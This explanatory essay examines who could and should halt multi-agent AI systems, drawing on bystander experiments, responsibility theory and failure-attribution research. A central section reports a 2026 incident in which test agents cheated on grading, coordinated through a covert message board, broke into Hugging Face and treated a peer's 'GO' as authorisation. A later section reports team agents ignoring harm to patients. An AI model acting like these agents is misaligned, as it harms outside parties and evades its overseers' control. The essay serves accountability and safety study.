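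Whether a group does better than one person seems to depend on how reliable the people are. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, re-examined 80 studies of bystanders. A person in need was more likely to get help from a lone bystander in 32 of them and from a group in the other 48. The lone bystander did better in situations where people on their own helped more than about 80 per cent of the time. This suggests giving a very dependable engineer sole charge of the switch that halts the system, and giving several people a switch if none of them is that dependable.

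Campos-Mercade also ran a laboratory experiment that shows why dependable people can do worse together. Participants could pay €3 to give a stranger €5, and in a group only one person had to pay. Of those who had paid when alone, 60 per cent paid in groups of three when they knew that few of their possible partners had helped before. Only 40 per cent paid when they knew that most had, apparently because the helpful participants relied on each other.

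The time it takes to halt a runaway system also matters. In Campos-Mercade (2020), *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, the person in need lost money until somebody stepped in. Individual members of larger groups waited longer and were less likely to help, but victims in those groups got help sooner and more often. About 30 per cent of participants never helped, and a larger group is less likely to consist entirely of such people.

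This evidence suggests that the worry about everyone waiting for everyone else is justified but easy to exaggerate. However, the participants could all see that help was needed, and they risked only a few euros. An engineer who halts another company's system is less certain that it needs stopping and has more to lose. Separate experiments test whether AI agents intervene.

### When several stops are needed

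*Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) describes a version of the game that needs at least k volunteers, who each lose c even if too few others join them. When k is two or more, everyone doing nothing is an equilibrium, because anyone who used a switch alone would lose c without changing the outcome.

Requiring more parties to act can also make the halt more reliable. If c/b stays at 0.1 but three of the five parties must act, a party's switch makes a difference only if exactly two of the other four use theirs. The probability of this is 6p²(1 − p)², which equals 0.1 when p is about 15 per cent and again when it is about 85 per cent. If each party expects the others to act less than 15 per cent of the time, its own switch is unlikely to matter, so it does nothing. If each expects the others to act more often than that, more parties find it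 worth acting, until each acts about 85 per cent of the time. The halt then fails only 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent when one party is enough.

A threshold of three could therefore work well among companies that trust each other but fail completely among those that do not. An older study that Kopányi-Peuker reviews offers some evidence that people respond to being needed. Students said they were more willing to volunteer when the group needed more volunteers, although the scenarios were hypothetical and nobody was paid.

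### False alarms

The obvious argument against a threshold of one is that any party can stop the system by mistake. If each of the five parties raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of days, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. The system would stop needlessly about eighteen times a year. With a threshold of three, needless stops would occur on about 0.001 per cent of days, or about once every 280 years.

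The opposite mistake is to leave the system running in a real emergency. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each party responds to an emergency 80 per cent of the time, again independently.

| Halting threshold | Each party's degree of responsibility if nobody acts | Days with a needless halt | Emergencies in which the system keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.9% | 0.03% |
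| 2 | 1/2 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.001% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 1/5 | almost none | 67% |

A threshold of two looks attractive here because it causes about one needless halt every three years and misses fewer than one emergency in a hundred. A threshold of five is hard to defend for anything dangerous. Even a threshold of one may not stay safe for long, because staff who face eighteen needless halts a year will be tempted to disconnect the switches.

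All of these figures depend heavily on the five parties acting independently. If they watch the same stock feed and it fails on 1 per cent of days, they may all raise the alarm together, and the system will then stop on 1 per cent of days whatever the threshold. If they all rely on the same overnight summary, they will miss the same emergencies. The 80 per cent is also unlikely to stay fixed, since people act less often when they know others could act instead.

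### Gaps and overlaps in group decisions

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use a stricter test of responsibility than Chockler and Halpern. They count an agent as responsible for an outcome only if, at some point in the decision, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. A responsibility gap exists if the decision can end in an outcome for which no agent is responsible.

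Their first example is the procedure for launching American Minuteman II missiles. The President must authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn their keys simultaneously. If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If the President gives the order and neither officer turns a key, nobody is responsible for the missiles not launching, because neither officer alone could have guaranteed a launch.

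Naumov and Tao study two-outcome decision procedures in which everyone knows what the others have already done. They prove that such a procedure has no gap if and only if every path the decision can take includes a point where one agent can force either outcome. They call this an "elected dictatorship", because the earlier steps in effect choose who decides.

None of the five-switch arrangements meets this condition if the parties choose simultaneously. With a threshold of five, nobody is responsible if the run continues, since no single party could have guaranteed a halt. With a threshold of one, all five are responsible if the run continues, but nobody is responsible if it stops, because no party could have made the other four leave their switches alone. With a threshold of three, nobody is responsible for either outcome. For a system that may do harm, the gap at a threshold of one is the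 least worrying, since it arises only when the run stops. It is also slightly artificial, because most people would hold whoever pressed the switch responsible for a needless halt. Naumov and Tao recognise a separate kind of responsibility for "seeing to it" that something happens, which their theorem does not cover.

When the freeze needs two approvals and both engineers refuse, who is responsible depends on the definition. Neither engineer is responsible under Naumov and Tao's test, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 under Chockler and Halpern's, and both are responsible under Braham and van Hees's. Naumov and Tao's requirement that an engineer could have guaranteed the freeze seems too strict for this case, since it would excuse both.

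The theorem is more useful for thinking about delegation. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean can decide a matter alone or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot and decides by majority. No committee member can force the result, so none is responsible for it. The dean is responsible even after delegating, because the dean could have decided either way. By the same reasoning, a head of purchasing who could halt the system but hands the decision to a panel is still responsible if the panel lets the system run.

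A companion paper, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025), studies the opposite problem, in which more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome. If the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, since each could have made it law. Naumov and Tao prove that when two agents decide in turn, each seeing what the other has done, the only way to prevent shared responsibility is to let one of them dictate the result. With more than two agents, the procedure must be an elected dictatorship, in which the agents elect one of themselves to decide alone.

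An on-call rota comes close to this if only the person on duty can operate the switch. It is then clear who failed to stop the system, but nobody can stop it if that person is asleep. If a second engineer also has a switch, their responsibilities overlap, but that seems worth accepting to have somebody else awake.

### Knowledge, power and duty

Degrees of responsibility depend on the actual facts, whether or not the parties knew them. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a party should have expected to bear, given what it believed before acting. In one example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The one with the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. If an engineer who could halt the system alone thinks there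 is a 20 per cent chance that the repeated orders are a harmful fault, and lets them continue, the engineer's degree of blame is 0.2. A lawyer might argue that any competent engineer would have been almost certain of the fault, which would raise the degree of blame to nearly 1. The definition can use either the engineer's actual beliefs or those of a competent engineer, and does not settle which to use.

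Knowing that something is wrong is also different from knowing how to stop it. Naumov and Tao discuss a man who must draw one of two straws without knowing which is short. He has, in one sense, a strategy for drawing the long straw, but nobody could fairly blame him for failing to follow it. They adopt a proposal by Vahid Yazdanpanah, Mehdi Dastani and colleagues that an agent must also know what its strategy is to be held responsible. Under that condition, an elected dictatorship no longer guarantees that somebody is responsible, because the person with the power to decide may not know how to use it.

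Treating the five switches as equal is also a simplification. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers voters who control different numbers of votes. One voter with a large block has degree 1, while another has only 1/2, because the second becomes decisive only if the first splits the block. The retailer's suppliers differ in the same way. The tool company can freeze everything alone, so its degree is 1 if nobody acts. If the orders would also end once both model providers suspended service, Provider A and Provider B each have degree 1/2. The tool company therefore has the highest degree, even though its staff saw only heavy use by a good customer, while Provider A, whose analyst understood what was happening, has half as much.

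None of these calculations depends on who was supposed to act. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which they think moral judgments need. With a threshold of one, a trainee in the retailer's accounts department who happens to know the console password has the same degree of responsibility as the night engineer. If both realise that the orders are out of control, they also have the same degree of blame, even though only the engineer is supposed to watch the orders.

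## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: who could have stopped the agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI employees had noticed agents misbehaving in related ways three times in the previous seven weeks, and each time the testing carried on or soon resumed. The incident is therefore a good case for examining whether people fail to stop a system because they lack the knowledge or authority to do so, or because they have both and don't use them.

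Most of what is public about the people involved comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report on 26 August along with a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, drew on about 1,300 transcripts and six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI limited their study to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response, so they did not check what its employees knew or decided.

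### How separate tests became one system

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

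OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store, a product called Artifactory. The agents found they could leave messages for one another there and reach the internet through it. Some began assigning work to other agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active.

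This was a multi-model system that nobody had designed, like the chain in which a supplier's agent finds a haulier's agent. Here, though, a single company was running all the agents.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that the grading program would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check their methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

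### Three warnings

Agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving each other messages on 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said whom the team told, if anyone.

On 11 June, OpenAI started training a "highly persistent" model that could read the messages earlier agents had left, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at a security conference. This seems to be the model that later led the attack. OpenAI has since found that training sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for communicating without permission. If someone had acted on the May warning, the model itself might have turned out differently.

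The second warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the software store as a message board and a route through the network. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required".

OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. Scanning a network is roughly what one would expect from an agent taking a hacking test, so the alert may have looked less serious than it was. The responders also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before.

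OpenAI does not say whom the on-call staff advised. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff "determined" that the run could continue, which would mean that they made the decision. If they only advised, somebody else may have had the authority to stop the run and relied on their judgment. An inquiry would have to establish whether the staff decided or only advised before it could identify who let the run continue.

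The agents' activity overloaded the store on 4 July and took it down. Responders investigated the next day and this time found the administrator-level break-in. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July, OpenAI had closed the weaknesses it knew about and brought a rebuilt store online. The on-call responders had known about the message board for eight days, but its existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

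Willison lists deleting the messages among the steps OpenAI took, which might suggest that someone involved in the repair knew about them, but OpenAI describes the deletion as a side effect of rebuilding the store.

On 7 July, OpenAI approved a restart of the tests it had paused. This was probably the easiest moment to prevent the attack, because whoever gave the approval only had to withhold it until somebody could explain how agents in separate runs had been helping each other. That would not have required finding the right controls or acting faster than the agents.

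The restart also has a clearer causal link to the attack than the advice of 27 June, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from tests launched on or after 7 July. Stopping the June run would have ended some unauthorised activity early and might have prevented the outage. It would not by itself have stopped anyone from launching a new test in July, though it might have if the halt had made senior people ask why.

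### The attack, and who ended it

The agents had regained internet access by early 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon. On 10 July, one of them shared login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they expanded a foothold in one part of the system into administrator-level access across several. They ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In all, Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

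OpenAI did not know the attack was happening. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed the runs, but they could not identify it. If so, something at OpenAI may have ended much of the attack by accident.

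Losing the coordinators did not halt the whole system. On 13 July, the remaining agents were still copying Hugging Face's code, and they broke into OpenAI's software store again. It is hard to tell how much difference the loss made, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same time.

Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to get the agents out of a customer's application they had taken over. One agent mistook its loss of access for an overloaded server and decided to wait for it to recover. Hugging Face could protect its own servers, but it had no way to stop the agents and did not know whose they were.

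Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attackers had taken any of its data. OpenAI could stop the attackers, and the two companies were now talking to each other, but neither knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

### A halt that took ten days

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual use of the software store's credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool, gained control of more of OpenAI's research systems, and created a new administrator account. At 17:34, an agent solved the challenge the test had actually set.

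The alert concerned credentials, and the responders had to work out that the cause was a test, so the delay does not necessarily mean that anyone hesitated. But they needed five hours to learn which system to stop, so they did not start with all the knowledge required to stop it.

On 20 July, the responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 sections of the store that the agents had used for messages, and blocked anyone from launching ExploitGym. They also asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details they had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of these because the attacker had used them. As Willison points out, this is how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

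OpenAI was also using the research model for other work, so blocking the test did not stop it. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference (the running of a trained model) for the main research model and models derived from it. OpenAI does not explain what was still running after the reported shutdown. On 29 July, staff found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family still in light use, and shut that down too.

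Stopping everything therefore took almost ten days, counting from the first stopped run. OpenAI reports no harm from the checkpoint it found last, and stopping the most dangerous work first made sense. Still, nobody seems to have had a complete list of what was running.

The agents also left behind things that later agents could use. On 19 July, a different internal model in a separate run found key material from the earlier break-ins and used it to make a new administrator credential, though no orchestrator had restarted anything. To keep a system like this from starting again, someone has to remove what the old runs left in shared storage as well as block new runs.

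### Whether any agent raised the alarm

The agents on the message board knew about the attack long before any person at OpenAI did. Wijk and colleagues searched the agents' transcripts and found that between three and six agents considered warning humans, but none did. One agent reasoned that reporting the exposed credentials was not its task. Others concluded, without checking, that they had no way to report anything. Some instead raised their concerns on the message board, where the other agents were organising the attack.

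The investigators did this search with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they caution that its analysis was unreliable. The model could easily have missed an agent that briefly considered warning someone. An actual warning is less likely to have gone unnoticed, because someone at OpenAI would presumably have received it.

Few agents on the message board refused to take part. Of the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in, though some perhaps only briefly. That figure cannot be applied to AI agents generally, or even to the other agents in the test, because the 533 were already using an unauthorised channel, often to cheat. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never joined that channel. OpenAI also quotes some agents that turned away, including one that wrote "clearly unethical.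 We won't", but turning away does nothing to stop the others.

Many of the agents that joined recognised that attacking another company was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is close to the excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway, which Thompson rejects when officials use it. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the grading, 25 as acting on an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as trying to help the other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail.

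Agents also treated one another's messages as permission. One agent had stopped because its instructions did not cover harm to real systems. A second agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead.

The agents had conventions for stopping, with messages such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, which they used mostly to avoid interfering with each other's work. In one case, an agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed this as an attempt to manipulate a person, and the first obeyed. In another, an agent announced a risky step, allowed about forty seconds for a veto, and proceeded when none came. Wijk and colleagues don't describe any agent vetoing the attack as a whole.

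OpenAI therefore could not count on any of the roughly 1,200 agents that might have observed the attack to report it. This does not make the agents answerable for the attack.

### Who had what, and when

The table shows which of the four elements needed to halt the agents each party had. OpenAI has not published the rules its staff worked under, so several entries are inferences from what people did.

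| Who and when | Knowledge | Authority | Means | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, around 26 May | Saw messages and forbidden internet access | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| On-call staff, 27 June | Knew of the message board and the route through the network, but apparently not the administrator access | At least to advise | Probably | To assess the alert |
| Response leaders, 5 to 7 July | Knew of the break-in at the store, but not what the messages meant | Probably | Yes, because the tests were already paused | Yes |
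| OpenAI, 11 to 13 July | Did not know of the attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face, 13 July | Knew of the attack, but not its source | Over its own systems | Over its own systems | To protect its own systems |
| OpenAI's responders, 19 July | Enough to act after several hours | Yes | Yes, but slow and incomplete | Yes |

The on-call staff of 27 June came closest to having all four before the attack, but it is unclear whether they had the authority to order a halt. If they did, there was no stopping gap that day, and they misjudged what they saw. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were not clear enough. The staff may have been in a similar position to the captain of the Deepwater Horizon, who did not know what he was allowed to do.

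On 7 July, the people who could have kept the tests paused did not understand what the agents' messages meant, and the people who knew about the messages had either not told them or not made the point clearly enough. Both groups worked at the same company. During the attack itself, the problem was split between two companies, because Hugging Face could see the intruders while OpenAI could have shut them down.

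In June, people probably had both the knowledge and the authority to stop the agents but did not use them. In July, some people had the knowledge and others had the authority.

### The case for a many-hands failure

Those who see the incident as a true problem of many hands can point to the number of people who contributed. One team saw the messages in May, other staff assessed the alert in June, and leaders handled the outage in July. Other employees had given many separate runs the same credential for the store, or had designed the training that rewarded cheating. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the researchers running the tests received no warning from the monitoring systems.

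People outside OpenAI also contributed to the attack. The software store had flaws that its maker had not discovered. Hugging Face users had left their login details in public, and ExploitGym's creators had included tasks that may have had no solution. Most of these people did something fairly ordinary, and none of them could have foreseen the attack from their own part in it.

OpenAI says that behaviour of this kind does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. A security responder might see a scanned network and a compromised server, while an alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what people intend, might be more struck that the agents were talking to each other. On this view, no single employee ignored a clear warning of the attack, because each group had only a fragment that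 looked manageable.

### The case for identifiable decisions

The other reading starts from the fact that OpenAI trained the models, chose the tests, hosted the store and employed everyone who could have stopped the runs. The halting threshold was one, because OpenAI could have shut down all of its agents without asking another company. It could also have told its on-call staff to report any communication between agents that were supposed to be isolated.

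On this reading, particular decisions stand out, including the advice of 27 June, the approval to restart on 7 July, and whether to monitor the tests. OpenAI already had systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It says that its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after it knew what to look for. But somebody either decided not to use the earlier version on agents that were being tested for hacking with their safeguards reduced, or failed to decide whether to use it.

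Senator Josh Hawley, who is investigating OpenAI, takes a strong version of this view. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called it reckless to continue testing after staff had detected the behaviour. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he called the leadership's decisions reckless.

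Recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known risk. That might describe the on-call staff in June, if they understood what they had found. It fits the leaders less well if, as OpenAI says, they did not grasp the significance of the messages. The leaders may still have been negligent in not knowing, since they had just found an administrator-level break-in by their own agents and could have asked what else their staff had seen.

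OpenAI says in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary published the same day it says that they "should have". "Could have" means only that an earlier response was possible, while "should have" comes close to admitting that somebody had a duty to respond.

The second reading is more convincing about who could have stopped the agents. Many people contributed to the attack, but far fewer could have prevented it, and at least two of the chances to do so were decisions that somebody at OpenAI made. The first reading better explains why those decisions went wrong. But when teams in the same company don't share information, the company can fix that by telling people what to report and to whom. The problem would have been much harder to fix if the on-call staff had worked for one company and the people approving the restart for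 another, so the incident is weaker evidence about systems that several companies run together.

Outsiders still cannot say which individuals made the decisions, because OpenAI has not named them or described their roles in any detail. Records could largely solve this problem of identification, unlike the difficulty Thompson had in mind. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*), and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena later that month. In November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice had since served one too. These demands are addressed to the company, but the answers could show who received the advice of 27 June and who approved the restart ten days later.

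## Experiments on finding the faulty agent and on agents stopping one another

When the retailer's managers find out about the 6,000 cases of water, they will want to know which component went wrong. If they can learn this from a good log, much of the problem of many hands is poor record-keeping. They may also wonder why none of the forty running copies stopped the others. Experiments on AI agents provide evidence on both questions, though the evidence on stopping is less direct.

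### Naming the agent and the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model can read the log of a failed run and find the fault. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 logs from 127 multi-agent systems that failed to answer real-world questions. Three experts marked the agent responsible in each log and the step where it made its decisive error, defined as the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, or 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

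The researchers then gave the logs to a model, mostly GPT-4o, in different ways. The model named the right agent most often when it read the whole log at once. It was correct 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 21 per cent for random guessing. It named the right step most often when it went through the log one step at a time, but was correct only 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in naming the step fell almost to zero.

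The models were better at identifying the faulty agent across many runs than in a single run. In one system, every method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. That would help an engineer decide which component to improve, but it would not help an inquiry into a particular incident.

Part of the difficulty came from the logs, which record what each agent wrote but omit the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that developers could not reliably find the fault from such logs in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When cases. They collected 220 new failures with complete records, from which a model named the right agent 65.9 per cent of the time and the right step 30.3 per cent. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. Letting the model rerun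 the system from a suspect step raised its step accuracy to 33.3 per cent.

Missing inputs matter most when several companies are involved. Provider A has its own model's inputs, but the retailer may have only the outputs. Unless the contracts give the retailer access to the inputs, its investigators will have to work from logs that lack them.

Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, improved on the earlier methods by choosing what the model reads. Their method works backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and details, such as numbers, that recur across steps. On the original Who&When logs, it named the right agent up to 70 per cent of the time and the exact step up to 47 per cent. Luo and colleagues always gave the model the correct answer to the question the agents had failed, whereas the 14.2 per cent figure is an average of tests with and without that answer.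 With the answer, the best 2025 method found the step in about 20 per cent of the logs, and newer models raised this to about 30 per cent, so better models and better methods both contributed to the improvement.

The faulty step is still hard to find in long runs. Luo and colleagues also tested their method on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, this time without the correct answers. It found the exact step in at most 24 per cent of these runs and came within five steps in 36 per cent. A night's work by forty copies of two models would probably resemble these runs more than the short ones.

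| Study and records | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, outputs only | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Luo and colleagues, same logs as Zhang | 184 | up to 70% | up to 47% |
| Luo and colleagues, long runs | 1,140 | up to 52% | up to 24% |

### When experts blame different steps

All these scores are based on the assumption that each failure has one correct explanation. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark 289 logs independently and found that the experts disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. In one example, two analysts put the mistake at different steps because one thinks the agents should have begun by searching the web, while the other accepts their decision to begin by writing code.

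In and colleagues conclude that the earlier tests underrated the models, because a model could lose marks for a defensible answer. When they asked models for several answers to the same failure, the answers together covered much the same range as the experts' answers. They suggest first fixing the steps that every expert blames.

This is close to Thompson's worry that even a full record might not identify who is responsible. But the experts disagreed about what the agents should have done, which the people who build a system can often decide in advance. If the retailer's engineers write a rule that no component may repeat an order without checking for an open one, an investigator can apply it. Experts also agree more readily on which agent was at fault than on which step. In Chen and colleagues' first round of labelling, agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where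 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The definition of the fault also affects who gets the blame. Suppose Provider A's model wrongly reports that an order has lapsed, and a checking component meant to catch repeated orders lets the replacement through. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, Provider A's model is at fault because it made the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would instead fault the checking component. They hold that when another component has the job of catching an error, the decisive step is the one where that component misses it.

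The second rule is closer to how Thompson picks out important causes, which is by what we would normally expect of the person concerned. It also suits failures to stop something, but it works only if somebody has given a component the job of checking. A company that buys an automatic fault-finding tool should know which rule the tool applies, especially if the result will decide which supplier pays.

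### Failures of design and of communication

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified the kinds of failure instead of looking for one faulty agent in each run. They developed their categories with six expert annotators and applied them to 1,642 records from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. System design accounted for 44.2 per cent of the failures, problems between agents for 32.3 per cent, and poor checking of results for 23.5 per cent. Design failures include agents repeating steps or losing track of the conversation, while problems between agents include failing to ask for clarification and ignoring what another agent has said.

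The 32.3 per cent of failures that arose between agents could support the view that nobody answers when a multi-agent system fails, since such a failure may not be either agent's fault. The larger share attributed to design supports the opposite view, because people design systems. If the retailer's system repeats orders because nobody gave it a record of open ones, an investigator can ask who was supposed to provide that record. These shares come from a set of test tasks, though, and could be quite different in commercial systems.

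In one type of failure, at 12.4 per cent, agents did not recognise when their task was over and they should stop. This is different from continuing after someone has ordered a halt, but agents that miss the end of a task make a halt from outside more necessary.

Cemri and colleagues studied systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends their classification of failures to agents that work for different parties and keep their own records. Some failures appear only among such agents, including one called "undiscovered capability". The tool company's power to freeze the retailer's account would be an example if no other company's agent or engineer knew about it.

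### From diagnosis to an alarm

A method for finding the faulty agent is more useful for assigning blame than for stopping a run in time. It starts with a run already known to have failed, but the night engineer has to decide whether a run is failing. The engineer also doesn't need to know which agent is at fault. Freezing the account at four in the morning would have stopped the water orders whether Provider A's model, Provider B's model or the supplier had made the mistake. Naming one agent might delay a halt if the engineer stopped only that copy and the orchestrator replaced it.

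The engineer must identify which system to halt. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders had to trace an alert to a particular test, but they did not have to work out which agent made the decisive error, or at which step.

Some researchers have begun to adapt fault-finding to runs that are still in progress. *AgentForesight* (2026) describes a small model that checks a multi-agent run at each step and either lets it continue or raises an alarm. The model's training data pairs safe runs with failed ones in which several judges confirmed the decisive error.

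*CatchBench* (2026) measures how early in a run a method can warn of failure. It uses 660 runs from tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which four models each attempted 165 tasks. After the first quarter of a run, the best method had an 81 per cent chance of giving a failing run a higher risk score than a successful one, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Seeing the whole run raised the figure only to 82 per cent, so most of the warning signs appeared early.

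Even so, an engineer could not simply halt the system at every warning. If the scores for good and bad runs follow bell curves of equal width, a balanced cut-off would catch about 73 per cent of the bad runs and wrongly flag 27 per cent of the good ones. If one night in a hundred goes badly at the retailer, the engineer would order about 36 needless halts for every bad night caught. Runaway orders may, however, be easier to spot than a customer-service agent's mistakes. A warning of this quality is better used to wake someone than to shut the system down. It provides some of the knowledge needed for a halt, but not the authority or the means to carry one out.

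### Whether agents in a team step in

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. A project manager divided the team's work among eight coders. The experiments used five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose between missing patients and going over budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching the required 27 would have cost $1,445 per patient even if no one was treated needlessly.

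The teams usually missed more patients than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent or of the same team on another task.

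Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did each of these less often than a single agent did. Some agents saw the harm and ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on catching sepsis. When the researchers adjusted for differences in testing, noticing and fixing, the advantage shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

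The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from those numbers. The model that labelled the transcripts had each run's outcome in its input, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

In the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager or having agents review one another's work for safety. A group chat helped somewhat with the two strongest models. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked better. Combining a safety lead with written safety requirements worked most reliably. In a separate test on writing consulting proposals,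 an independent ethics lead also brought a team's work above the single agent's standard on one model.

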